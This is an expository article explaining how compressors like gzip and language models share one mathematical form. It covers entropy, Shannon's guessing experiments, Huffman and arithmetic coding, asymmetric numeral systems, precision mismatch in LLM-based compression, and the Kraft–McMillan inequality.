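# Compression as prediction: how gzip-style coders and language models share one mathematical form

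## Codes, probabilities and log loss

Lossless data compression re-encodes a file in fewer bits so that a decoder can restore the original exactly. The program gzip, a free general-purpose compressor from 1992, does this mainly by replacing repeated stretches of data with short references to earlier occurrences. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to each possible continuation. The two tasks are closely related because a program that predicts a file well can be used to compress it, and a compressor contains implicit predictions about the data. Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) supplied the mathematics that connects the two, along with much of the vocabulary.

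### Symbols, codewords and predictions

A file is a string of symbols from a fixed alphabet. The symbols may be bits, letters, or bytes (groups of eight bits, with 256 possible values). For a language model, they are tokens, which are usually a few characters long. The code length of a string is the number of bits a compressor uses to encode it.

A code can save bits by giving common symbols short codewords and rare ones long codewords. Telegraph operators already did this, using a single dot for E. But when codewords differ in length, the decoder has to work out where each one ends. A prefix code makes this possible by ensuring that no codeword is the beginning of another. Shannon's example has four letters, A, B, C and D, with codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111, so the bits 0110100 can only mean A, C, B, A. If the letters occur with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, this code averages 1.75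 bits per letter, compared with 2 for codewords of equal length.

How common a symbol is depends on what came before it. U is a fairly rare letter in English, and after Q it is almost certain. A predictive model takes account of this. It is a rule that gives every possible next symbol a probability, based on the symbols so far (the context), with the probabilities adding up to one. Such a rule also fixes a probability for the whole file, through the chain rule:

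P(x₁x₂…xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁…xₙ₋₁)

Suppose a model assigns P(T) = 0.1 at the start of a text, P(H | T) = 0.4 and P(E | TH) = 0.6, where the upright bar means "given". Its probability for the opening THE is 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.024. The probabilities of all strings of the same length add up to one. With an extra symbol for "end of file", the model can cover strings of every length.

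The ideal code length of a string, in bits, is minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability. For THE that is 5.38 bits. Because logarithms turn products into sums, this equals the sum of the code lengths of its letters, which are 3.32 bits for T, 1.32 for H and 0.74 for E. A symbol takes one bit if its probability is 1/2, ten bits if it is 1/1024, and zero bits if it is certain. A model cannot encode a symbol to which it gives probability zero, so practical models give every symbol at least a small probability.

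In 1948 Shannon showed how to build a prefix code in which every codeword is less than one bit longer than its ideal length, which is log₂(1/p) bits for a message of probability p. His method ranks the possible messages from most to least probable. For each message, it adds up the probabilities of all the messages ranked above it, writes the sum as a binary fraction, and keeps as many places as the ideal length, rounded up. For three symbols with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the sums are 0, 1/2 and 3/4, or .0, .10 and .11 in binary, so the codewords are 0, 10 and 11.

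### Entropy and the price of a wrong model

That three-symbol source is enough to define most of the remaining terms. Its entropy is the average ideal code length when the model's probabilities are the source's own:

½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits per symbol

Suppose a coder treats the three symbols as equally likely. It uses log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, for each symbol, whatever the source produces. The cross-entropy, which is the average code length when the source's output is encoded using the model's probabilities, is therefore also 1.585 bits. It exceeds the source's entropy of 1.5 bits by 0.085 bits, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between source and model. In general, this divergence is the sum of p × log₂(p/q) over all symbols, where p is the source's probability for a symbol and q is the model's. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities agree.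 Over a million symbols, the mismatch adds about 85,000 bits. The divergence also depends on which distribution is the source and which is the model. Using the code 0, 10, 11 on a source whose symbols are equally likely adds 0.082 bits per symbol instead of 0.085.

The true probabilities of English prose or Python code are unknown, so for real files one measures log loss instead. Log loss is the ideal code length of what occurred, usually averaged per symbol, and its expected value is the cross-entropy. Developers train language models by adjusting their weights to lower the log loss on a large body of text. This is equivalent to minimising the compressed size of that text, apart from a change of units and not counting the size of the model itself.

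The units do cause confusion. Language-model researchers generally use natural logarithms and average per token, so their losses come in nats per token. One nat is 1/ln 2, or about 1.443, bits. They also report perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss per token; log-perplexity is the average itself. A perplexity of 8 means that the model did as well as if it had faced eight equally likely tokens at every step. Compression researchers prefer bits per byte, the number of compressed bits divided by the number of original bytes, on which scale uncompressed data stands at 8. The conversion is:

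bits per byte = (nats per token ÷ 0.693) ÷ (average bytes per token)

If a model has a loss of 2 nats per token on a text that averages 4 bytes per token, its loss is 2.885 bits per token, or 0.72 bits per byte, and the ideal compressed file is 9% of the original size. Its perplexity is e², about 7.4. A second model whose tokens average 3 bytes could compress the same text to the same size with a loss of 1.5 nats per token and a perplexity of about 4.5. Its perplexity is lower only because its tokens are shorter. Comparisons between models with different tokens, or between a language model and gzip, should therefore use bits per byte.

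### What the source coding theorem promises

Codewords have whole numbers of bits, but most ideal code lengths are not whole numbers. In the course notes *An overview of the source coding theorem*, Murray (2014) uses a source that emits 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. Its entropy is 0.469 bits per symbol, but a code for one symbol at a time has to use a full bit for each. Coding symbols in pairs reduces the average to 0.645 bits per symbol if 00, which has probability 0.81, gets a one-bit codeword and the other pairs get codewords of two, three and three bits. With blocks of N symbols, rounding the ideal code lengths up adds less than one bit per block, or less than 1/N of a bit per symbol.

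Shannon's source coding theorem gives the limit of lossless compression. If a source has an entropy of H bits per symbol, no lossless code can average fewer than H, but a code for long enough blocks can average as close to H as one likes.

The proof in Murray's notes works by counting. In a block of 1,000 symbols from the 0.1 source, the ideal code length is the sum of 1,000 independent contributions, so it is nearly always close to its average of 469 bits, with a standard deviation of about 30. A block with an ideal code length of about 469 bits has a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁶⁹, and there cannot be many more than 2⁴⁶⁹ such blocks, or their probabilities would add up to more than one. The coder therefore only has to number the few blocks, out of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, that the source is likely to produce, and add a flag for the exceptions. A substantially shorter list would not work. If each block's number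 were even 1% shorter, the list would have only 2^(0.99NH) entries, and the probability that it contains the source's output would approach zero as N grows.

The theorem has conditions that matter for real files. Murray's version assumes that the symbols are independent draws from one distribution. Shannon's version is more general. It allows symbols to depend on earlier ones if the source is ergodic, which means roughly that every long output has the same statistics. A source that tosses a coin once and then produces only English or only machine code forever is not ergodic. Both versions assume that the code's designer knows the probabilities. Both also concern averages over a source's output, so neither gives the shortest possible description of any one file.

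Entropy is a property of a source, or of a description of one, and a file does not specify the source that produced it. Shannon was aware of this difficulty. The digits of π come from a definite calculation, so a source that produces them has zero entropy, and the receiver could run the same calculation. An encoder that treats the same digits as random needs 3.32 bits for each.

### Why no compressor shortens everything

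A second limit does not depend on probabilities. There are 2ᴺ different files of N bits but only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter files, including the empty one (Roughan, 2013, *Information Theory*, lecture slides). Because the decoder must be able to tell files apart, a lossless compressor must give different files different outputs, and therefore cannot shorten every file of N bits.

The same count shows that large savings must be rare for every lossless compressor. To save at least 10 bits, the output must have N − 10 bits or fewer, and there are only 2ᴺ⁻⁹ − 1 such outputs, so fewer than one in 512 N-bit files can be shortened that much. Fewer than one in 2⁹⁹ can be shortened by at least 100 bits, which is less than 13 bytes.

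Gzip can routinely shrink text files to well under half their size because the files people keep are a tiny and unusual fraction of all possible strings. Any compressor favours some files over others, and its usefulness depends on favouring the kinds people keep. Other files need only grow slightly, since a single extra bit is enough to mark a file as "stored unchanged". Steinruecken's *Lossless Data Compression* explains this in terms of probability: a compressor gives shorter descriptions to more probable objects, and designers can match a compressor to almost any distribution they choose.

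### People as predictors

The idea of treating a human language as a source of symbols with probabilities also dates from 1948. To illustrate it, Shannon generated imitation English by hand. For pairs of letters, he opened a book at random, picked a letter, opened the book elsewhere, read until that letter appeared, and wrote down the one after it. He then repeated the process with the new letter. Doing the same with whole words produced a text containing the phrase "frontal attack on an English writer". This procedure was a very small language model that took its probabilities from a book. Using several rough methods, Shannon estimated that English is about 50% redundant when patterns up to about eight letters long are considered, meaning that its entropy is about half what it would be if all letters were equally likely and independent.

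Tables of letter statistics could not cover longer contexts, because the number of possible contexts grows too fast. But anyone who speaks English already knows a great deal about these statistics. *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) describes how Shannon used this knowledge. He had a subject guess an unfamiliar passage letter by letter, with the space counted as a 27th letter. After a wrong guess, the experimenter supplied the correct letter before the subject went on to the next. In one passage of 129 letters, the subject guessed 89 correctly. Most mistakes came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where many continuations were still possible.

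Shannon then wrote the passage out again with a dash for every correct guess and the actual letter for every wrong one. Dashes replaced most of the text, but no information was lost. If the subject had a twin, identical "mathematically, not just biologically", the twin would make the same guess whenever the context was the same. The twin could then guess through the passage from the beginning, keeping each guess where the record has a dash and using the recorded letter everywhere else. The twin would always have the same context as the first subject had, and so could recover the whole passage.

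In another version of the game, the subject kept guessing each symbol until right, and the record listed the number of guesses each one took. For a passage of 102 symbols, 79 of these numbers were 1 and only eight were above 5. The twin can decode this record too. Guessing has turned the complicated dependence between letters into a string of mostly 1s, which a simple code can compress.

To measure the entropy, Shannon took a hundred fifteen-letter samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson, for which the subject could consult frequency tables and a dictionary, and ran a similar test with 100 preceding letters known. In that test the first guess was right 80 times out of 100. An upper bound on the entropy follows from the frequencies of the guess numbers: the numbers can be turned back into text, so a code for them is also a code for the text. The lower bound is the smallest entropy that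 could give rise to those frequencies, and would be exact if, at each point, a few letters were equally likely and all others impossible. Together with the earlier figures from tables, the results show how much context is worth:

| What the predictor uses | Bits per character (26 letters and space) |
|---|---|
| Nothing: all 27 equally likely | 4.76 |
| Letter frequencies | 4.03 |
| One preceding letter | 3.32 |
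| Two preceding letters | 3.1 |
| 100 preceding letters, human guesser | between 0.6 and 1.3 |

The last row is a rough estimate. The upper bound rises from 1.8 bits with seven letters known to 2.1 with fourteen, which must be sampling error, since more context cannot raise the true value. The lower bound strictly holds only for a perfect predictor, although Shannon's rough calculations suggested that it also holds for human predictors. The text came from one book, and newspapers, scientific writing and poetry were generally harder to guess. The range is also not directly comparable with bits per byte on a modern text file, which includes capitals, digits and punctuation.

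A record of guesses is useful only to a receiver who has the same predictor as the sender, and two copies of a program can meet that condition far better than two people. If the program gives probabilities rather than guesses, arithmetic coding can turn them into a compressed file of almost exactly the ideal length. Conversely, any compressor that produces a prefix code can be used to give each string a weight of 2 to the minus its code length. The Kraft inequality guarantees that these weights never add up to more than one, so they behave like probabilities. If both conversions work as described, gzip and a language model each define a probability distribution over strings, though they differ in the probabilities they assign.

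## Turning a predictor into a compressor: arithmetic coding

Arithmetic coding is the standard way to turn a model's probabilities into a compressed file. Its output is less than two bits longer than the file's ideal code length, regardless of the file's length or the source of the probabilities. Codes that give each symbol its own codeword can lose a fraction of a bit on every symbol. When the model predicts well, these losses can add up to several times the information in the file.

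### The cost of whole-bit codewords

Huffman coding, published by David Huffman in 1952, is the best-known code that gives each symbol its own codeword. gzip uses it as its final step. The encoder merges the two least probable symbols into a group, then treats the group as one symbol with their combined probability. It repeats this until only one group remains. Each merge adds one bit to the codeword of every symbol in the new group, so the rarest symbols get the longest codewords. No other prefix code for single symbols has a shorter average length.

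Even so, Huffman coding does badly on very predictable data. Suppose a source emits 0 with probability 0.99 and 1 with probability 0.01. Its entropy is 0.081 bits per symbol, but no codeword can be shorter than one bit, so the compressed file is twelve times longer than necessary. The ideal code length of a 0 is only 0.0145 bits, so 69 zeros in a row carry about one bit of information.

The loss is always less than one bit per symbol, and it matters most when prediction is good. The course notes *Lecture 5, Part 1* give the example of a machine-learning model that needs only about 0.3 bits per symbol. Huffman coding would more than triple the size of the compressed files.

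Coding symbols in blocks, as in Murray's example, reduces the loss only slowly. For the 0.99 source, blocks of ten need 1,024 codewords and still use at least 0.1 bits per symbol, because every block takes at least one bit. Duda (2013), in *Asymmetric numeral systems*, gives an example with three equally likely symbols, where blocks of ten need 59,049 codewords and still waste about 0.003 bits per symbol. Block coding is impractical for a language model. Meta's Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so a code for pairs would need more than 16 billion codewords, and the encoder would have to build a new code at every step because the probabilities depend on the context.

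### Encoding a file as an interval

Arithmetic coding represents a whole file as a single number between 0 and 1, rather than giving each symbol its own codeword. According to *Techniques for Inverted Index Compression* (2019), Peter Elias had the idea before 1963 but did not publish it because it seemed to require infinitely precise arithmetic. Jorma Rissanen and Richard Pasco developed practical versions in 1976.

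The encoder starts with the interval [0, 1), which includes 0 but not 1. For each symbol in the file, it then does three things:

1. It runs the model on the text so far to get a probability for every possible next symbol.
2. It divides the current interval into one piece per symbol, in alphabetical order, with widths proportional to those probabilities.
3. It keeps the piece that belongs to the symbol that actually comes next.

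In symbols, the update is:

new lower end = old lower end + old width × (total probability of the symbols earlier in the alphabet)

new width = old width × P(symbol | context)

Take a two-letter alphabet and the file aab. Suppose the model gives the three letters that occur probabilities of 1/2, 2/3 and 1/4:

| Text so far | Next letter | Its probability | New interval | New width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
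| (none) | a | 1/2 | [0, 1/2) | 1/2 |
| a | a | 2/3 | [0, 1/3) | 1/3 |
| aa | b | 1/4 | [1/4, 1/3) | 1/12 |

In the last step, *a* had a probability of 3/4 and would have taken the lower part, from 0 to 1/4. The final width is the product of the three probabilities, so it equals the model's probability for the whole file. The ideal code length is log₂ 12, or 3.58 bits.

The encoder still has to specify a number in this interval using as few bits as possible. A string of bits gives the first digits of a binary fraction, which narrows the number down to an interval. The bit 0 stands for [0, 1/2), 01 for [1/4, 1/2) and 010 for [1/4, 3/8). That last interval extends beyond 1/3, so the encoder needs one more bit. The string 0100 stands for [1/4, 5/16), which lies entirely inside [1/4, 1/3), so 0100 is the compressed file. The whole interval has to fit because other data may follow in the same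 stream, and the number must stay inside [1/4, 1/3) whatever bits come after 0100.

### Decoding with the same predictor

The decoder has its own copy of the model and starts with the bits 0100, which represent the number 1/4. Before any text is decoded, the model gives each letter a probability of 1/2. The number 1/4 lies in the lower half, so the first letter is a. The decoder gives this letter to the model as context and gets probabilities of 2/3 for a and 1/3 for b, which divide the interval at 1/3. Since 1/4 lies below 1/3, the second letter is also a. With the context aa, the dividing point is 1/4. Each piece includes its lower end, so 1/4 belongs to the upper piece, and the third letter is b.

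At every step the decoder has the same context the encoder had, like the twin in Shannon's guessing experiment, so the file doesn't need to include a table of probabilities. The model can even change during coding, as long as the encoder's and decoder's copies change in the same way.

The decoder needs to know when to stop. The file can state its length at the beginning, or the alphabet can include an end-of-file symbol. MacKay (2002), in a draft of the textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, gives an example with such a symbol. The model always gives the end symbol a probability of 0.15 and divides the rest between a and b according to how often each has occurred. Under this model, the string bbba and its end symbol have an ideal code length of 7.98 bits, and the encoder produces the nine bits 100111101. It can write the first bit only after the second b, then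 writes three more after the a and the last five after the end symbol. Bits and symbols therefore do not correspond one to one, which allows a symbol to take up less than a bit.

### Why the loss is less than two bits

Let P be the model's probability for the whole file, which equals the width of the file's final interval. The strings of k bits divide [0, 1) into equal cells of width 2⁻ᵏ. If k is one more than log₂(1/P) rounded up to a whole number, each cell is at most half as wide as the file's interval.

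A cell starts less than one cell width above the lower end of that interval. It ends less than two cell widths above the lower end, so it lies completely inside the interval, and its k bits are a valid compressed file. Rounding up added less than one bit, so k is less than log₂(1/P) + 2.

This limit applies to the whole file. For a million symbols from the 0.99 source, the ideal length averages about 80,800 bits, or 10 kilobytes. Arithmetic coding adds at most two bits to that, while Huffman coding of single symbols produces 125 kilobytes. For aab, the formula gives k = 5, but four bits were enough because the interval happened to begin exactly at the start of a cell.

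Arithmetic coding closely resembles Shannon's 1948 code, in which the encoder first had to rank every possible message by probability. An arithmetic coder orders messages alphabetically instead. This can add one extra bit per file, but it lets the encoder find the file's interval from next-symbol probabilities alone. As MacKay notes, the encoder has to compute probabilities only for contexts that occur in the file, whereas a Huffman code for long blocks has to account for every possible block.

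### Finite precision

A million symbols from the 0.99 source would narrow the interval to a width of about 2⁻⁸⁰⁸⁰⁰, which ordinary computer arithmetic cannot represent. *Arithmetic Coding*, a set of lecture slides by Roweis (2006), describes the remedy. Whenever the interval lies entirely within [0, 1/2), [1/2, 1) or [1/4, 3/4), the encoder and decoder both double its width.

If the interval lies in the lower half, the next bit is 0, and if it lies in the upper half, the next bit is 1. In either case the encoder can write the bit and drop it from memory. If the interval lies in the middle region, the next bit is still undetermined, but the bit after it must be the opposite. The encoder counts these postponed bits and writes them once the undetermined bit is known.

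For aab, the first a gives [0, 1/2). The encoder writes 0 and stretches the interval back to [0, 1). The second a gives [0, 2/3), and the b narrows it to [1/2, 2/3). The encoder writes 1 and stretches this to [0, 1/3), then writes 0 and stretches it to [0, 2/3). A final 0 selects [0, 1/2), which fits inside that interval. The output is 0100, as before, but the encoder never needed more than a few digits for any number.

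Practical coders also round the probabilities to whole multiples of some small unit. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) estimate that, for n symbols and B bits of precision, this adds a number of bits proportional to n × 2⁻ᴮ, which is negligible with 32 or 64 bits of precision. Coarser arithmetic can add more. *Techniques for Inverted Index Compression* cites an implementation that can add up to 0.02 bits per symbol. That would hardly matter for most text, but it would make a file from the 0.99 source a quarter larger.

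### Asymmetric numeral systems

The main modern alternative to arithmetic coding is asymmetric numeral systems (ANS), a family of methods that Duda developed. An ANS coder stores its state in a single natural number, x, whereas an arithmetic coder has to track both ends of its interval.

Adding a digit to the end of a binary number x roughly doubles it, so each digit adds one bit of information. ANS generalises this by changing x to about x/p when it adds a symbol with probability p, so the symbol adds log₂(1/p) bits.

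Suppose the symbol 0 has probability 1/4 and the symbol 1 has probability 3/4. The numbers 0, 1, 2, 3, ... are labeled with the repeating pattern 0, 1, 1, 1, so a quarter of them are labeled 0. The encoder's state is a number x. To add a symbol, the encoder moves from x to the number that is labeled with that symbol and has exactly x smaller numbers with the same label. Starting from x = 5, adding a 1 leads to 7, because five smaller numbers (1, 2, 3, 5 and 6) are labeled 1. Adding a 0 then leads to 28. The decoder reads the label of 28, which is 0, and counts seven smaller numbers with that label, so the previous state was 7. The label of 7 is 1, and five smaller numbers share it, so the state before that was 5.

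The decoder recovers the symbols in the reverse of the order they were encoded, so an encoder normally works through the file from back to front. With a language model, the encoder must first run the model forwards over the whole file and store the probabilities. To keep x small, the encoder moves the lowest bits of x to the output whenever x grows beyond a fixed range.

The advantage of ANS is speed. A table of a few kilobytes can hold the coder's entire behaviour for an alphabet of 256 symbols. Duda reports that an implementation by Yann Collet decoded about 50% faster than a fast Huffman decoder, with compression close to that of arithmetic coding. The general-purpose compressors Zstandard and LZFSE use ANS. But each table works for only one set of probabilities, so if a model's probabilities change with every token, it is better to calculate the new state by formula, as in the example.

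### Only better prediction makes the file smaller

An arithmetic coder needs only a list of probabilities and the symbol that occurred, so a language model can replace a table of letter frequencies without any change to the coder. Apart from rounding losses, the coder's output is at most a couple of bits per file longer than the ideal length, so any larger saving has to come from better predictions.

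*Training LLMs over Neurally Compressed Text* (2024) reports results for English web text compressed with the same arithmetic coder and two different models. The text shrank by a factor of 1.73 with fixed byte frequencies and by a factor of 5.49 with a language model of three million parameters. The language model's log loss on held-out text was 1.457 bits per byte, and 8 ÷ 1.457 is 5.49, so the compressed size agreed with the log loss to three digits.

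Lowering the training log loss therefore shortens the compressed training text, as Delétang and colleagues point out. A new file also compresses to a smaller size only if the improvement carries over to text the model was not trained on.

### Zero probabilities and mismatched machines

In arithmetic coding, a symbol with probability zero would get an interval of no width and could not be encoded. The formula a language model uses to compute probabilities always gives positive results, but rounding can still turn a very small probability into zero. Coders therefore reserve at least one unit of probability for every symbol. In the 2024 experiments on web text, the unit was 2⁻¹⁴, so the most surprising byte could take 14 bits. Reserving one unit for each of the 256 byte values uses at most 1.6% of the total probability. Llama 3.1 has more tokens than the 16,384 units available at this precision,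 so it would need a finer scale.

A harder problem is that the encoder and decoder must compute identical probabilities. Suppose that, while decoding aab, the decoder calculates the probability of a after aa as 0.7501 instead of 0.75. The dividing point moves from 0.25 to about 0.25003. The received number, 0.25, is now below the dividing point, so the decoder produces aaa.

Even if the number is not so close to a dividing point, the decoder usually produces a wrong token eventually, because each further symbol narrows the interval while the displacement stays the same size. After about 13 more bits of output, a displacement of one part in 10,000 is as wide as the interval. The wrong token then becomes part of the context, so all later predictions are wrong too.

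Small differences of this kind are common in neural networks. Computers round the result of each addition, so the sum of many numbers depends slightly on the order of addition, and graphics processors divide such sums among many parallel units. A different chip, software version or batch size can change the last digits of the result. The last digits can also differ between the encoder and the decoder because the encoder has the whole file and can process many tokens at once, while the decoder has to recover them one at a time.

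Adler and Tang (2026), in *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression*, propose a coder that tolerates small differences, called PMATIC. Its basic idea is to round the probabilities so that both machines arrive at the same value. Rounding alone is not enough, because two nearly equal numbers can lie on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. The encoder therefore sends an additional "helper bit" to tell the decoder when this might happen:

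1. The encoder represents each token by a fixed number of bits (17 for Llama 3.1) and codes them one at a time. The model's token probabilities determine how likely each bit is to be 1, given the token's earlier bits.
2. Both machines divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal bins. If the encoder's probability is at least a distance δ from every boundary between bins, it sends the helper bit 0, and both machines use the centre of the bin.
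3. If the probability is closer than δ to a boundary, the encoder sends the helper bit 1, and both machines use the boundary itself.

In one of the paper's examples, δ is 0.01 and there are four bins, with boundaries at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. A probability of 0.482 becomes 0.375, the centre of its bin, and a decoder that calculated 0.49 would get the same value. A probability of 0.507 is too close to the boundary at 0.5, so both machines use 0.5.

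Adler and Tang prove that decoding is always correct if no logit differs by more than 2δ between the machines. Differences of that size change the probability of any bit by at most δ. After a helper bit of 0, the decoder's value therefore lies in the same bin as the encoder's. After a 1, it lies within 2δ of the correct boundary, and the bins are wide enough that no other boundary is as close. Both machines use the same fixed probability for every helper bit, so logit differences do not affect these bits.

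The protection makes files larger. Wide bins make the probabilities less accurate, while narrow bins make more of the helper bits 1 and so harder to compress. Adler and Tang measured compression with Llama 3.1 on a computing cluster. They also compressed 150 short files on one MacBook Pro and decompressed them on another with a different chip:

| Coder used with Llama 3.1 | Wikipedia extract, % of original size | *Emma*, % of original size | Files recovered on the second laptop |
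|---|---|---|---|
| Plain arithmetic coding | 7.8 | 6.1 | None |
| PMATIC, δ = 0.00001 | 8.5 | 6.6 | Not reported |
| PMATIC, δ = 0.001 | 13.5 | 11.0 | None |
| PMATIC, δ = 0.01 | 24.9 | 21.1 | All |

The only setting that worked between the laptops made the files more than three times as large as plain arithmetic coding did. They were still about half the size of gzip's, although the test put gzip at a disadvantage, at least for *Emma*, because the novel was split into 5-kilobyte pieces, which contain little earlier text to refer back to.

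At δ = 0.01, helper bits took up 34% of the compressed files on average, and some of that space looks avoidable. The coder gave each helper bit an 8% probability of being 1, but only 1.1% of them were. At that setting, encoding a 0 takes 0.12 bits, or about two bits for a 17-bit token.

The theorem does not fully guarantee the success at δ = 0.01. In a sample comparison of the two laptops, most logit differences were below the required 0.02, but some were larger. A larger difference does not always cause an error, and no errors occurred in these 150 files, but that is weak reassurance for a backup that someone may want to open on unknown hardware in ten years.

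*A Model-Driven Lossless Compression Algorithm Resistant to Mismatch* (Hu and Tang, 2026) describes an alternative that is closer to Huffman coding and allows more flexible assumptions about how the two machines' predictions differ, especially for the most probable tokens. It compressed better than gzip in the paper's tests. A coder can also record each token's rank in the model's list of predictions, much as Shannon recorded the number of guesses, so that the two machines' predictions need to match only in order. Developers can also make the model's calculations exactly reproducible, though this slows it down somewhat.

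### Why compressed files look random

One of the failed laptop tests used a short Wikipedia article about the Russian film *Crush*. With plain arithmetic coding, the article decoded as a jumble of advertising for crushers and grinding mills. The decoder recovered the start of the title before going wrong, but its output still consisted mostly of recognisable words. As MacKay describes, an arithmetic decoder that receives random bits produces a random sample from its model. Once the two machines' results differed, the rest of the compressed file was effectively random to the decoder, so it produced the sort of text to which Llama gives a high probability.

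If a file is a typical sample from the model, its compressed form looks like a series of fair coin tosses. Each output bit records which half of a range contains the file's number, and under the model's probabilities the two halves are equally likely, whatever the earlier bits were. If the bits had a pattern, a second compressor could use it to shorten the file further, but the source coding theorem rules that out on average when the model matches the source.

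No model matches real text exactly, so some pattern should remain in its compressed output. *Training LLMs over Neurally Compressed Text* tries to exploit this. It uses a three-million-parameter model to compress web text, cuts the output into 8-bit tokens, and trains larger models, with 25 million to 2 billion parameters, to predict those tokens. The hope was that the small model would remove simple patterns such as spelling and the larger ones could learn the rest. Each token would also cover more than one byte of the original text, which would save computation.

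The larger models learned nothing and, at every size, gave all 256 tokens the same probability. A second experiment showed that the small model leaving too little to learn can't fully explain this. When the researchers compressed the text using only fixed byte frequencies, the result took 4.62 bits per byte. The small language model could encode such text in 1.46, so more than two-thirds of the compressed data was redundant. The larger models still found no pattern in it, which shows that data can look random to a powerful model without being well compressed.

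The coding procedure caused the difficulty. To interpret the next few bits, a model has to reconstruct the current interval precisely, and that interval depends on all the earlier text. The researchers tested this by training a model to write out a passage given its compressed form. The compressed form did not detectably help the model, which predicted 76.98% of the bytes correctly, compared with 76.86% for a model without access to it.

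Resetting the coder and the small model after every 16 bits of output made the data learnable, and a model trained to decompress then reached 95% accuracy. The resets reduced the compression factor from 5.49 to 2.66, because the small model kept losing its context and some bits at the end of each block went unused. The best model trained on such blocks had 2 billion parameters and reached a log loss of 0.94 bits per byte, compared with 0.87 for a model of the same size trained on ordinary tokens.

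## Turning a compressor into a predictor

Any lossless compressor defines a probability distribution. A string with a code length of L bits gets the weight 2⁻ᴸ, and by the Kraft–McMillan inequality these weights sum to at most 1, so they can be treated as probabilities. Predicting the next symbol from them takes one more step, which is only approximate for real programs such as gzip.

### The Kraft–McMillan inequality

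A code is uniquely decodable if there is only one way to split any run of codewords back into messages. Every prefix code has this property, and so do some other codes. If L(x) is the length of the codeword for message x, then for every uniquely decodable code

S = Σ 2^(−L(x)) ≤ 1

where the sum covers all messages. Leon Kraft proved this for prefix codes in 1949. As in arithmetic coding, a string of L bits stands for an interval of width 2⁻ᴸ between 0 and 1. Two such intervals overlap only if one string is the beginning of the other, which never happens in a prefix code. The intervals therefore fit side by side between 0 and 1, and their widths add up to at most one.

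Brockway McMillan extended the result to all uniquely decodable codes in 1956. A short proof looks at lists of k messages. Multiplying out Sᵏ gives one term for each list, equal to 2 to the minus the total length of its codewords. Different lists must produce different bit strings, so at most 2ᵐ lists have a total length of m bits. Each of them contributes 2⁻ᵐ, so together they contribute at most 1. If the longest codeword has M bits, m can take at most kM values, and therefore

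Sᵏ ≤ kM

If S were greater than one, the left side would grow exponentially with k, while the right side would grow only in proportion to k. With S = 1.01 and M = 20, the limit fails at k = 1,000, where the left side is about 20,960 and the right side is 20,000. So S can't exceed one. If a code has infinitely many messages, the same argument shows that the sum over any finite selection of them is at most one, so the total is too.

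A compressor can give every file a different output and still violate the inequality. The codewords 0, 1, 00 and 01 are all different, but their weights add up to 1.5, and the bits 00 could mean either the third message or the first message twice. This ambiguity doesn't show up on a disk because the operating system records where each file ends. The gzip format marks its own end, so the inequality applies to it directly.

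### What it means when the weights fall short of one

Suppose a code for three messages uses the codewords 00, 01 and 10. If a message x has a codeword of L(x) bits, its weight is 2^(−L(x)). The weights add up to S = 3/4, because no message uses 11. The code wastes bits, since the third codeword could be shortened to 1. Dividing each weight by S gives the implied distribution, Q(x) = 2^(−L(x)) / S, in which each message has a probability of 1/3. The ideal code length under Q is 1.585 bits, but the code uses 2. The difference of 0.415 bits is log₂(1/S), which is the same for every message.

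If a source produces messages with probabilities P, the average code length splits into three parts:

average code length = entropy of P + divergence between P and Q + log₂(1/S)

The divergence measures how badly the compressor predicts, while log₂(1/S) measures how many bits it would waste even if its predictions were perfect.

Gzip wastes at least 144 bits per file. Its format wraps the compressed data in at least 18 bytes, which include a format label, the original length and a checksum for detecting damage. With fixed settings, the input file determines all of these bytes. The remaining data would still be uniquely decodable without them, so S is at most 2⁻¹⁴⁴. The 144 bits are negligible in a large file but can be most of the output for a short one. Raschka (2023) shows gzip turning the 11 characters of "hello world" into 31 bytes.

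### Predicting the next symbol

The implied distribution covers whole files. The probability that the symbol b follows the opening x is the total weight of all files that begin with xb, divided by the total weight of all files that begin with x. Computing this exactly is infeasible because there are about 10²⁴ ways to continue a file by ten bytes, and each would need a separate run of the compressor.

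Delétang and colleagues use a shortcut, which treats 2^(−L(x)) as the probability that the data begins with x. The chain rule then gives each possible next symbol b a score, which is the ratio of two such probabilities:

score of b after x = 2^(L(x) − L(xb))

Dividing by the sum of the scores for all possible symbols turns them into probabilities. A symbol that adds one bit to the compressed length gets twice the probability of a symbol that adds two. Suppose an opening x has a code length of 40 bits, and the alphabet has three letters:

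| Next letter | Code length of x plus the letter | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 41 bits | 1/2 | 0.615 |
| b | 42 bits | 1/4 | 0.308 |
| c | 44 bits | 1/16 | 0.077 |

The scores add up to 13/16, so the last column is each score divided by 13/16. L(x) cancels in this division, so it only matters for checking whether the scores add up to one, as they would if the shortcut were exact.

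### Why the rule is rough for gzip

A gzip file contains a whole number of bytes, so its length changes in steps of eight bits and the scores change by factors of 256. In the example, x takes 5 bytes and all three continuations take 6, so each letter gets a probability of 1/3. If x had taken 46 bits instead, adding the same three letters would have given 47, 48 and 50 bits, or 6, 6 and 7 bytes. a and b would then get 49.9% each, and c would get 0.2%. Each letter adds the same number of bits as before, so the probabilities differ only because x ends at a different point within a byte.

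With 256 possible bytes, the scores often differ too little to give the best byte a high probability. Suppose one byte makes the compressed file one byte shorter than any of the others. Its score is 256 times that of each other byte, but there are 255 others, so its probability is only 50.1%. A program that samples from this distribution will pick one of the others about half the time.

The fixed 18 bytes cancel when the rule subtracts one length from another, but they distort any calculation that uses the lengths themselves, especially for short inputs.

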